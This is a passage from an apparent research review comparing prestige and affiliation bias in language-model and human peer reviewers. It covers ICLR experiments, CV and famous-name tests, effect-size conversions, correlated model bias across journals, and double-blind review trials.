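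The American universities allow a cleaner comparison, because MIT and Savannah State had the same two invented authors, Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson. GPT-4o mini rated MIT higher on 51 papers and Savannah State higher on 13. For QwQ the split was 72 to 22, and for the smaller DeepSeek model it was 52 to 22. These models therefore responded to the institution even when the country and the names stayed the same. Savannah State, not one of the African or Vietnamese universities, had the worst record of all 16 institutions in five of the nine models. (It is a historically Black university, so a racial association is another possible reason.)

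Country may still have an additional effect in other models. With Gemini, the lower-ranked universities in the United States, Germany and China won 8.6% of their comparisons on average, while the four in other countries won 6.5%. The difference is small, and it may arise because those four are less well known. Other researchers vary the two cues separately, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) examines how region, national income and academic status affect models' decisions.

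### Seniority and publication record

The team also kept the institution fixed and varied the author details in the prompt, apparently on 126 of the papers. One test compared a senior principal investigator, who heads a research group, with an undergraduate. Gemini gave the senior author a higher hard rating on 40% to 48% of papers, depending on the institution and on whether ICLR had accepted the paper, and gave the undergraduate a higher one on 2% to 6%. Llama 3.1 70B rated the senior author higher on only 2% to 10%. The other test compared an author with 100 publications at top venues with an author who had none. GPT-4o mini rated the author with 100 publications higher on 35% to 52% of papers and almost never lower. Ministral rated that author higher on only 6% to 11%, although the study's text gives 20% as the minimum for every model.

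In all nine models, the publication record produced a larger lead than the institution. For GPT-4o mini, the lead was about 41 percentage points for the publication record and 9 for the institution. The two cues were not equally strong, because a hundred publications against none is an extreme contrast. But the order agrees with the economics experiment, where the author's name mattered more than the university.

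## Prestige given as a sentence, an author line or a CV

The effect of an author's institution on a language model's scores differed by a factor of nearly twenty between two experiments with ICLR papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found gaps of about a point on a ten-point scale. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found gaps of about a twentieth of a point and concluded that the models had no affiliation bias. Wang and colleagues described the institution in the instructions to the model, while Alharbi put affiliations on the manuscripts.

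The table shows how much each version changed the average score compared with the same papers without author information. The brackets give 95% intervals for the first experiment.

| Model | Form of the cue | Prestigious | Not prestigious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Sentence in the instructions | +0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | 1.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | Sentence in the instructions | +0.29 (0.21 to 0.38) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) | 0.88 |
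| Qwen2.5-VL | Affiliation on the manuscript | +0.01 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Pixtral-Large | Affiliation on the manuscript | +0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

### A sentence in the instructions

Wang and colleagues used 100 papers from ICLR 2025, split equally between talks, "spotlights", posters and rejections, and removed the authors' names and institutions. For two of the three versions of each paper, they added a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). The sentence attributed the paper to a "world-leading lab" in one version and a "lesser-known institution" in the other. The "lesser-known institution" label lowered the scores of 88% of the papers.

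Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as more than four times as large as the bonus. This is true only for Gemini 2.5, where the ratio is barely above four (0.85 against 0.21). The penalty is twice the bonus for GPT 5.1 and about three times the bonus when the two models are averaged.

They conclude that AI referees penalize unknown institutions more readily than they reward famous ones. But the sizes of the penalty and the bonus also depend on the model's default assumption about an unlabeled paper. Under statistical discrimination, a label shifts the reader's estimate in proportion to the distance between the named group and the group the reader had assumed. Gemini's default would then lie about 80% of the way from a lesser-known institution to a world-leading lab (0.85 out of 1.06), and GPT 5.1's about 67%. A reader who assumes that a polished machine-learning paper comes from a good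 lab would produce this asymmetry without being especially harsh on unknown institutions.

A more serious problem is that the sentence may work as a hint, because people use the system prompt to tell a model what they want. An editor who tells a referee that a paper comes from a lesser-known institution implies that this should matter, and a compliant referee may mark the paper down to please the editor. The experiment would then partly measure obedience to the person asking for the review.

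The labels' wording is also unclear. The article's main text gives the wording above, but a figure caption has "flagship laboratory" and "small team". A small team can work at a famous university, so if the caption is right, the low label did not describe an institution's prestige.

### Affiliations on sound and flawed manuscripts

Alharbi tested two open models that can read figures as well as text, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The submission deadline fell after both models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the papers. Each model reviewed every manuscript with no authors listed, with authors at highly ranked universities, and with authors at invented institutions whose names made them sound small and obscure. It reviewed each version three times with the figures and three times without them.

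For 55 of the manuscripts, Alharbi also made versions with planted errors, 145 in total. Some changed a number in the abstract to contradict the results, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times instead of 2.25. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Okike's team had used planted errors in the same way.

The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Compared with blind review, the odds ratio for finding an error was 1.09 with a prestigious affiliation (*p* = 0.19) and 1.04 with an obscure one (*p* = 0.49). These *p*-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 and 0.93 to 1.16. Even an odds ratio of 1.24 would raise a 12% detection rate only to about 15%. So affiliation had at most a modest effect on scrutiny, although the models found so few errors that there was little scrutiny to reduce.

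The scores give more evidence of a prestige effect than Alharbi suggests. Both models rated the prestigious version highest and the obscure version lowest, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 points. The article's text gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, but if the true gap varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the margin of error for 165 papers would be about 0.05, so the gaps could be real.

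They are also typical of earlier results. In *Justice in Judgment*, where the author's name and affiliation came right after the title, the median estimated gap was 0.04 points. The editor's scores in *Prestige over merit* differed by 0.8 points out of 100. Thus, from gaps of about the same size, some researchers have reported bias in every model and others have reported none in any.

Small gaps also matter more when a model scores good and bad papers almost the same. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections in Alharbi's sample an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When shown no figures or author information, both models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so a gap of 0.05 is a quarter of that range.

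The invented institutions may have weakened the cue. Alharbi acknowledges that they test unfamiliarity and a modest-sounding name rather than an established low reputation.

### Position and wording

The form of the cue could explain most of the difference between the two experiments. An affiliation on a manuscript is a few words among thousands, and it signals prestige only if the model has learned how the university ranks. A sentence in the instructions is hard to overlook, and "world-leading" states the ranking outright. But Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 are also newer than Alharbi's two models, and they may react more strongly to prestige in any form.

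In a small test, the economist Sergey Popov (2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rate the writing in a short exam answer from 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral or named Claude as the author. The label's effect varied with the delivery method, although the model and text stayed the same. When Popov sent the filename and text together through an outside service, the Claude label raised the average from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov used Claude's own software, with the text still in the prompt, the averages were 5.57 and 5.58. When the model opened an uploaded file instead, the label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

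The same label on the same text therefore produced a bonus, no effect and a penalty. This exploratory check used only one document, and the label named an AI model rather than a university. Still, differences in the form of the cue could plausibly explain the conflicting results about affiliation.

An experiment could separate the effects of position and wording by giving one model four pairs of versions of each paper. Two pairs would contrast "a world-leading lab" with "a lesser-known institution", once in the instructions and once on the title page. The other two would contrast MIT with Savannah State in the same two places. If the instructions act as a hint, moving either contrast to the title page should shrink the gap between the paired versions. If the effect comes from the explicit ranking, "a world-leading lab" should keep most of its effect in either place.

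### Invented CVs and famous names

Sajeva and Merialdo supplied much more information about the author. They took 500 abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, 100 from each of five fields, and had Llama 3 8B write an impressive CV and a weak one for each first author. Four models scored the abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including the clarity of the aims, the results and the grammar. They scored each abstract under three conditions: with only the author's name, with the impressive CV and with the weak one.

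A separate test used 1,000 abstracts and the names of 100 famous researchers, 20 in each field. Its baseline was the title and abstract with no author.

| Model | Impressive CV | Weak CV | Famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Moderate rise | No significant drop overall | Moderate rise |
| Llama 3 70B | Largest rise | Drop | Large rise in most fields |
| Mixtral 8x7B | No significant rise | Among the largest drops | Moderate rise |
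| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No significant rise | Among the largest drops | Consistent rise |

Weak CVs changed scores significantly more often than impressive CVs or famous names did. This resembles the lopsided penalty that Wang and colleagues found, but it was partly due to the scoring scale, because many abstracts already had full marks on several criteria and a better CV could not raise those scores.

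To get around this, Sajeva and Merialdo based their detailed results on the lowest-scoring tenth of the abstracts for impressive CVs and famous names, and on the highest-scoring tenth for weak CVs. This choice can make chance differences look like bias, because a model's score depends partly on accidents of the prompt's wording. Some of the lowest-scoring abstracts were unlucky with the first prompt, and their scores would tend to rise after any change to it, even an irrelevant one. The highest scores would tend to fall for the same reason.

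The team ran every experiment twice and got identical scores, but this doesn't rule out an accidental effect of the prompt, because an identical prompt would reproduce it. A neutral CV would have shown how much scores change just because the prompt is longer. The team also reports averages over all the abstracts, which avoid the selection problem but reintroduce the ceiling effect.

The test of famous author names did not include an ordinary name for comparison. GPT-4o mini rated papers lowest when they listed no author, so part of the increase under a famous name could come from listing any author.

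None of these results measures affiliation bias. The CVs included institutions but also described the rest of a career, and Sajeva and Merialdo say they did not isolate the affiliation.

### Do smaller models resist better?

Sajeva and Merialdo emphasise that Llama 3 8B, the smallest of their four models, was the least biased. They suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn more about authors and institutions in training.

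Their results support this only in part. Llama 3 8B responded more to impressive CVs than the larger models Mixtral and Claude did. Its clearest advantage was with weak CVs, which put the author's record in the prompt, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. If knowledge explained the advantage, it should have been greatest for famous names. Llama 3 8B had also written the CVs, so it was the only model given its own text.

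*Justice in Judgment* tested a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, and the larger model had the larger estimated gap in both. But the gaps for the two Llama models differed by only 0.01 points. Ministral also gave equal ratings in 93% of comparisons, against 81% for the larger Mistral Small, so fewer of its comparisons could show a gap.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from an experiment on recommending papers in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight models a research question and ten papers to choose from, listing each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indexes (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written). They swapped the venue, citation and author details between high-status and low-status papers but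 kept the titles and abstracts the same. With a neutral instruction, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their choice in 21% to 28% of cases. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did so in 45% to 74%.

Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with status. The models ran at their default randomness settings, so repeating a test might also have changed the choice, perhaps more often for the small models. But a second test gave a similar result. When the team inflated the details of middling papers, Qwen 2.5 chose them 43% more often than expected by chance, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them 8% less often.

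Smaller models are therefore not always less influenced by prestige than larger ones. The large and small models in these experiments also differ in maker, age and training, so size may not explain the differences in either direction.

### Institution, country and journal

Several experiments separate institutional prestige from other cues more cleanly, but they do not ask the model to review a manuscript. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models rate candidates from 0 to 10 in scenarios such as scholarships, research jobs and business loans. The candidates had the same credentials but came from four different universities.

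| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.53 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

On average, prestige added 0.185 points (interval 0.093 to 0.275), and a university in the United States added 0.126 (0.037 to 0.218). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country, but the two effects could be equal. In this design, the difference between the effects equals the Mexican university's lead over Framingham State, which is 0.058 points (−0.07 to 0.19).

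MIT accounts for nearly all of both effects, and the other three universities are within 0.08 points of one another. With only one university of each kind, the models may have given a bonus to a uniquely famous name rather than to prestigious universities or rich countries in general.

Ratings of candidates are a poor substitute for reviews, because education is one of a candidate's qualifications but not one of a manuscript's merits. *Justice in Judgment* tested two of the same models as reviewers, and the institution seems to have affected both models' ratings more when they were rating people. Llama 3.1 8B rated MIT candidates 0.33 points above those from Guayaquil, whereas its estimated gap as a reviewer was 0.01. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 0.23 and 0.09. The two studies used different universities, so the comparison is only approximate.

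Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache then varied whether the candidate had published in *Nature* or in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Publishing in *Nature* added 1.94 points (1.81 to 2.06), and MIT added 0.34 over Guayaquil (0.18 to 0.50). MIT's lead was 0.53 points among candidates published in the little-known journal, but 0.15 among those published in *Nature*. This would be expected if the models treat prestige as evidence, because a strong clue leaves less for a weak one to add. Ratings for candidates published in *Nature* were also close to 8, which may have left less room for an MIT bonus.

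Jinadu and colleagues found a similar order when three small models recommended papers. They estimated that the venue had a weight of 35% in the choice and the affiliation 3%. A manuscript under review has no venue yet, and the title page doesn't give an h-index. If the author is unknown, the affiliation may be the only clue to status. The weight of an affiliation can therefore depend on which other details appear with it, as well as on where the experimenter puts it.

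*Need or Reputation?* had five models play a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two researchers from different countries, so it did not test how models judge manuscripts or applicants. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, mainly when their countries were poorer. These large models may therefore have responded to need rather than reputation, and need should not matter in a review. The two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured requesters from the Global North. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, so these preferences affected decisions only when the models had to choose between requesters.

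### Labels and versions in the newest models

Popov's main experiments used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are much closer to the current state of the art. Each model rated the writing in four texts under six filenames, 152 times per combination. The filenames contained a person's name, an AI model's name or no name. None named an institution, but Popov cites a 2026 article by Marco Rospocher which found that institutional tier and publication metrics affected models' decisions.

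The effect of a label varied greatly between texts. Gemini 4 Argon rated documents from "Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than the same documents from "Sergey", but this average combines a 0.35-point penalty on an extract from a popular book with a 0.24-point bonus on the exam answer.

In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, Popov estimated what share of the variation due to labels was the same across texts. It was about 63% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If models treat affiliations as they treated these labels, an average gap near zero, such as Alharbi's, could result from larger bonuses and penalties on individual papers cancelling out, and some of these would still change decisions.

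Results from one version of a model may also not apply to the next. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review anonymised submissions to ICLR 2027. On the same 183 papers, the share of favourable ratings fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) to Opus 5.5 (released in September). Guo did not test for affiliation bias, but after such a shift, the same small bonus for prestige could change far more decisions by one version than by another.

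The rating scale can hide such a bonus completely. The twenty models Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 on a four-point scale in 473 of the 475 main-sample reviews.

Newer models also recognise more published papers. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on, the model named 27 first authors, all correctly. Wang and colleagues used papers that had been public for months, so GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 may have recognised some of them too.

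## Human and model gaps compared on one scale

Language models favour prestigious names and institutions, as people do in most of the experiments. It is harder to tell whether models do so less than people, because no published study appears to have given models and people the same manuscripts under the same attributions. Any comparison must therefore draw on separate experiments, which report their gaps in different units.

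### Converting the gaps

For yes-or-no verdicts, the first step is the odds ratio. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the odds of rejection were 65.4 to 34.6 (1.89) under the newcomer's name and 22.6 to 77.4 (0.292) under the laureate's. Dividing one by the other gives 6.5. In *Prestige over merit*, GPT-4o mini as reviewer rejected 7.2% of papers from less prestigious universities, compared with 6.7%, which gives odds of 0.0776 and 0.0718 and a ratio of 1.08. (The 6.7% is really the model's average over all papers. The rates for the two kinds of university, 6.9% and 6.4%, also give 1.08.)

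For scores, the usual measure is the gap divided by the standard deviation. A standard formula puts odds ratios on the same scale:

gap in standard deviations = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

Converting odds ratios to standard deviations assumes that each reviewer forms an underlying score and rejects the paper if that score falls below a cut-off. It also assumes that the scores follow a logistic distribution, which is close to a normal one. The odds ratio of 6.5 becomes 1.03 standard deviations, and the odds ratio of 1.08 becomes 0.04.

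For the American Heart Association abstracts, prestigious institutions did better even when reviewers saw no names, so that advantage has to be divided out. Their odds ratio for acceptance was 2.18 with names and 1.55 without, so showing names multiplied it by about 1.4 (2.18 / 1.55).

| Reviewer and material | Cue and comparison | Gap in original units | Odds ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
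| **People** | | | | |
| Finance researchers, one paper | Laureate's name against newcomer's, same university | 43 points in rejections | 6.5 | 1.03 |
| Orthopaedic reviewers, one invented paper | Eminent surgeons and their institutions against no names | 19 points in acceptances | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| WSDM reviewers, 500 papers | Top university against others, adjusted for blind scores | 6 points in acceptances | 1.58 | 0.25 |
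| Heart association reviewers, about 13,000 abstracts a year | Prestigious against other American institutions, names shown against hidden | 8.9 points in acceptances | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| Scientists, six abstracts | Elite against lower-status university | Near 0 on a scale from 4 to 20 | – | Within about 0.1 of zero |
| **Models** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, 100 ICLR papers | "World-leading lab" against "lesser-known institution" in the instructions | 1.06 and 0.88 points out of 10 | – | Spread not given; at least 0.17 |
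| GPT-4o mini, 30 economics papers | Top economist against lower-ranked one | 0.38 points out of 10 | – | 0.18 |
| The same, desk-review score | Harvard against no university | 0.21 points out of 10 | – | 0.10 |
| The same, recommendation | Harvard against no university | One of six steps | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini as editor, ten *PNAS* papers | Elite against less prestigious university | 0.8 points out of 100 | – | 0.08 |
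| The same model as reviewer | Elite against less prestigious university | 0.5 points in rejections | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Five open models, 200 transplantation papers | National Institutes of Health against Walter Reed | 2.1 points in top-half placements | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, 30 medical abstracts | Higher-tier against lower-tier affiliation | 1.7 points in acceptances | 1.07 if it accepts half | 0.04 |
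| Nine models, 252 ICLR papers | Higher-ranked against lower-ranked institution | 0.01 to 0.19 points out of 10 | – | Spread not given |
| Four of the nine, as decisions | Higher-ranked against lower-ranked institution | 6 to 13 points in acceptances | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, 165 ICLR papers | Highly ranked against obscure invented institution | 0.06 and 0.05 points out of 10 | – | Spread not given |

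Wang and colleagues report how far Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 moved their scores, but not how much the scores varied between papers. The standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot exceed 5, so the gaps must be at least 0.21 standard deviations for Gemini 2.5 and 0.17 for GPT 5.1. A standard deviation of 1 to 2 points is more plausible, and would put the gaps between about 0.4 and 1.1 standard deviations.

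The ratio for the transplantation papers combines comparisons made within each of the five models. Pooling the counts before comparing would dilute the ratio to 1.09, because the models start from very different rates. The odds ratio for GPT-3.5 depends on its acceptance rate. Its gap of 1.7 percentage points would give an odds ratio of 1.07 at an acceptance rate of 50% but 1.23 at 90%.

### Direction and size

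The gaps for models run in the same direction as those for people. Every model experiment in the table and four of the five human experiments have a gap in favour of the more prestigious side, although the model gaps for the transplantation papers could be due to chance. In the fifth human experiment, Nielsen and colleagues found essentially no gap.

The 6.5 for human reviewers and the 1.08 for GPT-4o mini don't show that the model is almost immune, because the first figure measures the effect of a Nobel laureate's fame and the second that of a university's prestige. In experiments that test affiliation more directly, the human gaps run from about zero to 0.25 standard deviations, and most of the model gaps from 0.04 to 0.18. The human figures at the upper end also include some effect of author prominence, because the heart association's reviewers saw names as well as institutions. Noise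 in the blind scores could plausibly have produced half of the university effect at WSDM, which would reduce that gap to about 0.13, within the models' range.

The human gap is much larger for fame. A laureate's name raised finance researchers' ratings by 1.03 standard deviations, while a top economist's name raised GPT-4o mini's by 0.18. Part of the difference arises because the human experiment compared the laureate with a newcomer who had 42 citations, while the model experiment compared top economists with lower-ranked ones who were still in the top quarter of their profession.

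Part of it also comes from the papers used. Pataranutaporn and colleagues included papers from unranked journals, which scored about three points lower than the rest and raised the standard deviation to about 2.1 points. Without that drop, the standard deviation would be roughly 1.5 points, and the same bonus for a top economist would be 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.18.

The standard deviations used to scale the human and model gaps don't measure quite the same thing. The human one measures how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, while the model one comes from a single model scoring many papers and mostly measures how much the papers differ. Aczel and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers, which implies that disagreement makes up about 66% of the variation in human ratings. To express a gap from a single manuscript in total standard deviations, we should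 multiply it by √0.66, or about 0.8. That lowers the laureate's advantage from 1.03 to 0.84, which is still far above the figure for GPT-4o mini.

A model's gap looks much larger when measured against the variation in the model's own scores for the same paper. *Justice in Judgment* estimated that Ministral 8B had a gap of 0.04 points and a typical variation of about 0.05 points between versions of one paper. On this scale, its gap is 0.8 standard deviations, about as large as the finance researchers' gap. But conferences choose between papers, so the spread of scores across papers is the better guide to how a gap affects those choices.

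### Small gaps on a narrow scale

Models tend to use a narrow part of the scale. In Alharbi's sample, a prestige gap of 0.05 points was a quarter of the range between the models' average scores for weak and strong papers. A quarter of the human range was 0.85 points. *Prestige over merit* also cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, which found that scores in fully AI-written reviews were too compressed to separate good papers from bad.

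This explains why the ICLR experiment with nine models appears twice in the table with such different results. In points, its gaps look trivial, but a small shift can change many decisions when scores are bunched together. The odds ratio depends on the acceptance rate without names, which is unclear from the paper. Assuming a rate of either 32% or 68% gives ratios from 1.3 to 2.1 for the four models tested this way, a range that includes the 1.58 at WSDM. The effect in those four is probably larger than is typical. Still, a model whose scores hardly respond to prestige may favour famous institutions about as much as people do once an editor applies a cut-off.

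The 1.08 for GPT-4o mini has the opposite problem. The ten *PNAS* papers had already been published, and the model almost never rejected most of them. If a single paper had received all the rejections, the overall rates of 6.4% and 6.9% would be 64% and 69% for that paper, an odds ratio of 1.25. Huber's manuscript, by contrast, was a borderline case. Howell's team expects the penalty to persist, and plausibly to widen, for unpublished papers closer to the threshold for rejection.

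The experiments also define prestige differently. Howell's team paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. Nielsen's lower-status universities all published enough research to appear in an international ranking. The contrast in prestige was therefore starker for the model than for the scientists, which may explain some or all of the difference between their gaps.

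### Reward and penalty

The table splits each gap into reward and penalty wherever an experiment had a neutral version for comparison.

| Reviewer | Reward for high prestige | Penalty for low prestige | Penalty as share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance researchers, anonymous invitation | 26 points | 17 points | 40% |
| Finance researchers, author named in invitation | 30 points | 4 points | 11% |
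| Gemini 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 80% |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, economics, MIT and Malaya | 0.29 | 0.04 | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini as *PNAS* editor | 1.1 | None (0.3 above neutral) | 0% |

The models differ, so they can't all match human reviewers. For Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, the penalty for a weak affiliation accounts for more of the gap than the bonus for a strong one. This is similar to the experiment by Sajeva and Merialdo, in which weak CVs had the more consistent effect. But GPT-4o mini shows almost no penalty in either of its experiments.

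The choice of neutral version probably matters more than the choice of model. For Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, the neutral version was an anonymous paper with no comment on its origin. In the economics experiment it was a named author with no university, and in the *PNAS* simulation it was a paper with no byline, which the model marked down. A reader who assumes that an unlabelled paper comes from a good laboratory has much less room to reward a famous laboratory than to penalise an obscure one. Changing the invitation alone moved the human share from 40% to 11%, so there is no fixed human balance for a model to reproduce.

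### Differences between fields

The human experiments in finance, surgery, cardiology and computer science used such different methods that their gaps cannot be used to rank the fields. Nielsen's survey is the only study in the table that asked several disciplines the same question, and it found no significant gap in any of them. Its least conclusive result was in cardiology, which is also the field of the heart association's abstracts, but that may well be a coincidence.

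The models' gaps are also widespread across fields. Sajeva and Merialdo found effects of similar overall size in computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology, although in computer science a famous name affected only some of the scoring criteria. *Justice in Judgment* found an average gap across its nine models in every area of machine learning. All nine favoured higher-ranked institutions in robotics and in applications of computer vision, while a few favoured lower-ranked ones in cognitive science and in papers about language models.

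The clearest ranking of fields comes from GPT-4o mini, which, when acting as a *PNAS* editor, penalised less prestigious universities most in the social sciences and least in the physical sciences. The statistical intervals for the three fields do not overlap, but each covers only three or four papers, and no human experiment has tested the same ranking.

### Causes that people and models may not share

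The human and model gaps could have different causes even if they run in the same direction. In-group favouritism may explain part of the human gap, as it perhaps did at the Paris workshop. A human reviewer may also have friends at a university or hope to work there.

A model has no employer or colleagues, so it can draw only on the prompt and on associations from its training. Those associations may include human favouritism, because people wrote most of the training text, but they would not depend on who is using the model. Howell's team suggests telling a model to act as a reviewer from a particular university and then varying the author's university. If the model favoured authors from its assigned university, it would be imitating in-group favouritism learned from people rather than showing a loyalty of its own.

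Factors that have little to do with prestige may also affect models' scores. When Wang and colleagues answered the models' criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence, Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by 0.42 points and GPT 5.1 by 0.65. Rewriting a paper's claims in cautious language lowered Gemini's scores by 0.52 and GPT's by 0.26. The label "lesser-known institution" had a larger effect than cautious wording in both models, but all three effects could partly reflect a general tendency to follow cues in the context.

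Howell's team proposes that companies have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but have not targeted institutional status. This would explain why demographic gaps are often small or reversed while the prestige gap keeps appearing. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a model before and after such training.

Like a human reviewer, GPT-4o mini could have been using the university as a clue to quality. The team also argues that prestige cannot have served as evidence in its simulation, because the manuscripts were identical and the affiliation therefore carried no information about them. But only the experimenters knew that the manuscripts were identical. The model received one version at a time, with no sign that the same text had also arrived from Harvard. A related defence of human editors does fail for the model, as the team points out. An editor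 with limited space might turn down a middling paper in the hope of a better one from a famous laboratory, but the model had no limit on acceptances and no other papers waiting.

### One bias repeated everywhere

Suppose that little-known colleges produce 1,000 papers that any fair reviewer would accept. Each author can try three journals, and each journal uses one reviewer.

In the first case, the reviewers are people, and one in ten rejects papers from such colleges because of the name. Of 1,000 papers, the first journal rejects 100, the second rejects 10 of those, and the third rejects 1 of those 10. In the second case, all three journals use the same model. Its bias is weaker and pushes only 2% of the papers below the acceptance threshold, so the first journal rejects 20. The other two journals also reject those 20, because the model gives the same answer each time.

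The model's bias affects a fifth as many first reviews as the human bias, but after three attempts it leaves 20 papers unpublished instead of 1. The human bias would have to affect about 27% of reviewers to leave as many unpublished (0.27³ is about 0.02).

The example assumes that the model always gives the same verdict and that human reviewers' prejudices are independent. In practice, a model's answers vary somewhat, journals use different prompts, and editors can overrule a review. People in one field may also share a low opinion of the same college, which would make trying another journal less helpful.

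Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports good to excellent agreement between ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only moderate agreement between the models and human experts. Some of the agreement between models may reflect the abstracts' real merits rather than shared errors.

The study argues that averaging a model's rating with others will make decisions more reliable, citing the formula used earlier for pairs of referees. That formula assumes independent errors. If *k* reviewers' errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging reduces the error variance to *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of its original size. Ten independent reviews cut it to 10%, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 cut it only to 55%. Averaging more reviews does not reduce a bias that all the reviewers share.

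### An experiment with both kinds of reviewer

Howell's team says that its results point in the same direction as those of human studies, but that it cannot tell whether the model "amplifies, mirrors, or attenuates" the human pattern. It suggests comparing human and model reviews of the same submissions as the next step. AAAI-26 and the study by King and Worthington had people and models review the same papers, but neither varied the authors' institutions.

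A matched experiment on people and models would need unpublished manuscripts, because a model may recognise published ones. Both would have to see the same bylines in the same place and fill in the same form. The bylines should combine famous and unknown authors with famous and obscure institutions, and a blind version would show whether prestigious bylines raise scores or obscure ones lower them. Asking reviewers to rank several papers as well as score them would help when scores fall in a narrow range. The researchers would also need to record where the human reviewers work, to separate in-group favouritism from a general preference for prestige.

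The human reviews would be harder to obtain than the model reviews. Suppose a famous institution raises the score of an unknown author's paper by 0.25 standard deviations when people review it and by 0.05 when a model does. Even if the model's gap were known exactly, detecting the difference of 0.2 would take about 390 human reviews per version, or nearly 1,200 for three versions (famous institution, obscure institution and blind). Huber's team received reports from 16% of the researchers it invited. At that rate, the experiment would need more than 7,000 invitations. If the reviews were spread over 40 papers, each version of each paper would get about ten.

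Reusing an old experiment would take much less work than running a new one, because Nielsen's team already has human ratings of six abstracts and a model could rate the same versions in minutes. But six abstracts are too few to represent science in general, the ratings date from 2019, and newer models may have been trained on the finished papers.

Researchers running a new experiment would also have to make sure that their human reviewers did not use language models, since a ban alone did not prevent this at ICML 2026.

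## Hiding the affiliation or telling the reviewer to ignore it

To reduce affiliation bias, a journal can hide authors' affiliations from reviewers or ask reviewers to ignore them. Researchers have tested hiding affiliations mostly on human reviewers, and instructions to ignore them mostly on language models. Hiding names has reduced the advantage of prestigious institutions in several settings, but some advantage usually remains, and it is hard to tell how much of what remains is due to bias.

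### Trials at two journals

Blank's *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (1991) reported a trial of 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*. For two years, every other paper went to referees without its author's name. An editorial assistant removed the name and affiliation from the title page and usually checked the first page for other clues, according to Snodgrass's 2006 review, *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*.

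Referees were more critical of papers when they could not see who wrote them. The acceptance rate for men was 15% with names and 11% without. Hiding authors' identities made little difference for those at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities and colleges, but authors at near-top universities and outside academia did worse. In some groups the acceptance rate fell by more than 7 percentage points.

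If the bonus had risen steadily with prestige, the biggest losses would have been at the top. Perhaps referees recognised many of the top authors anyway, so hiding their names changed little. The journal adopted double-blind review after the trial. Its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, thought the board had voted for the change because names affected which papers the journal published, even though the findings about bias were ambiguous. Laband quotes his explanation in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*.

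Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, ran a larger trial at *Functional Ecology*. Between 2019 and 2022 the journal received 3,739 research papers and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers. All authors had to submit an anonymous manuscript. The journal then chose half of the submissions at random and added a title page with the authors' details. The design is good because authors prepared their manuscripts in the same way for both kinds of review.

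According to STM Publishing's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year British Ecological Society trial*, authors from richer or English-speaking countries benefited when reviewers could see who they were, but anonymity made no difference to the gap between men and women. The analysis covered gender and country but not university prestige, so it is only indirect evidence on affiliation bias.

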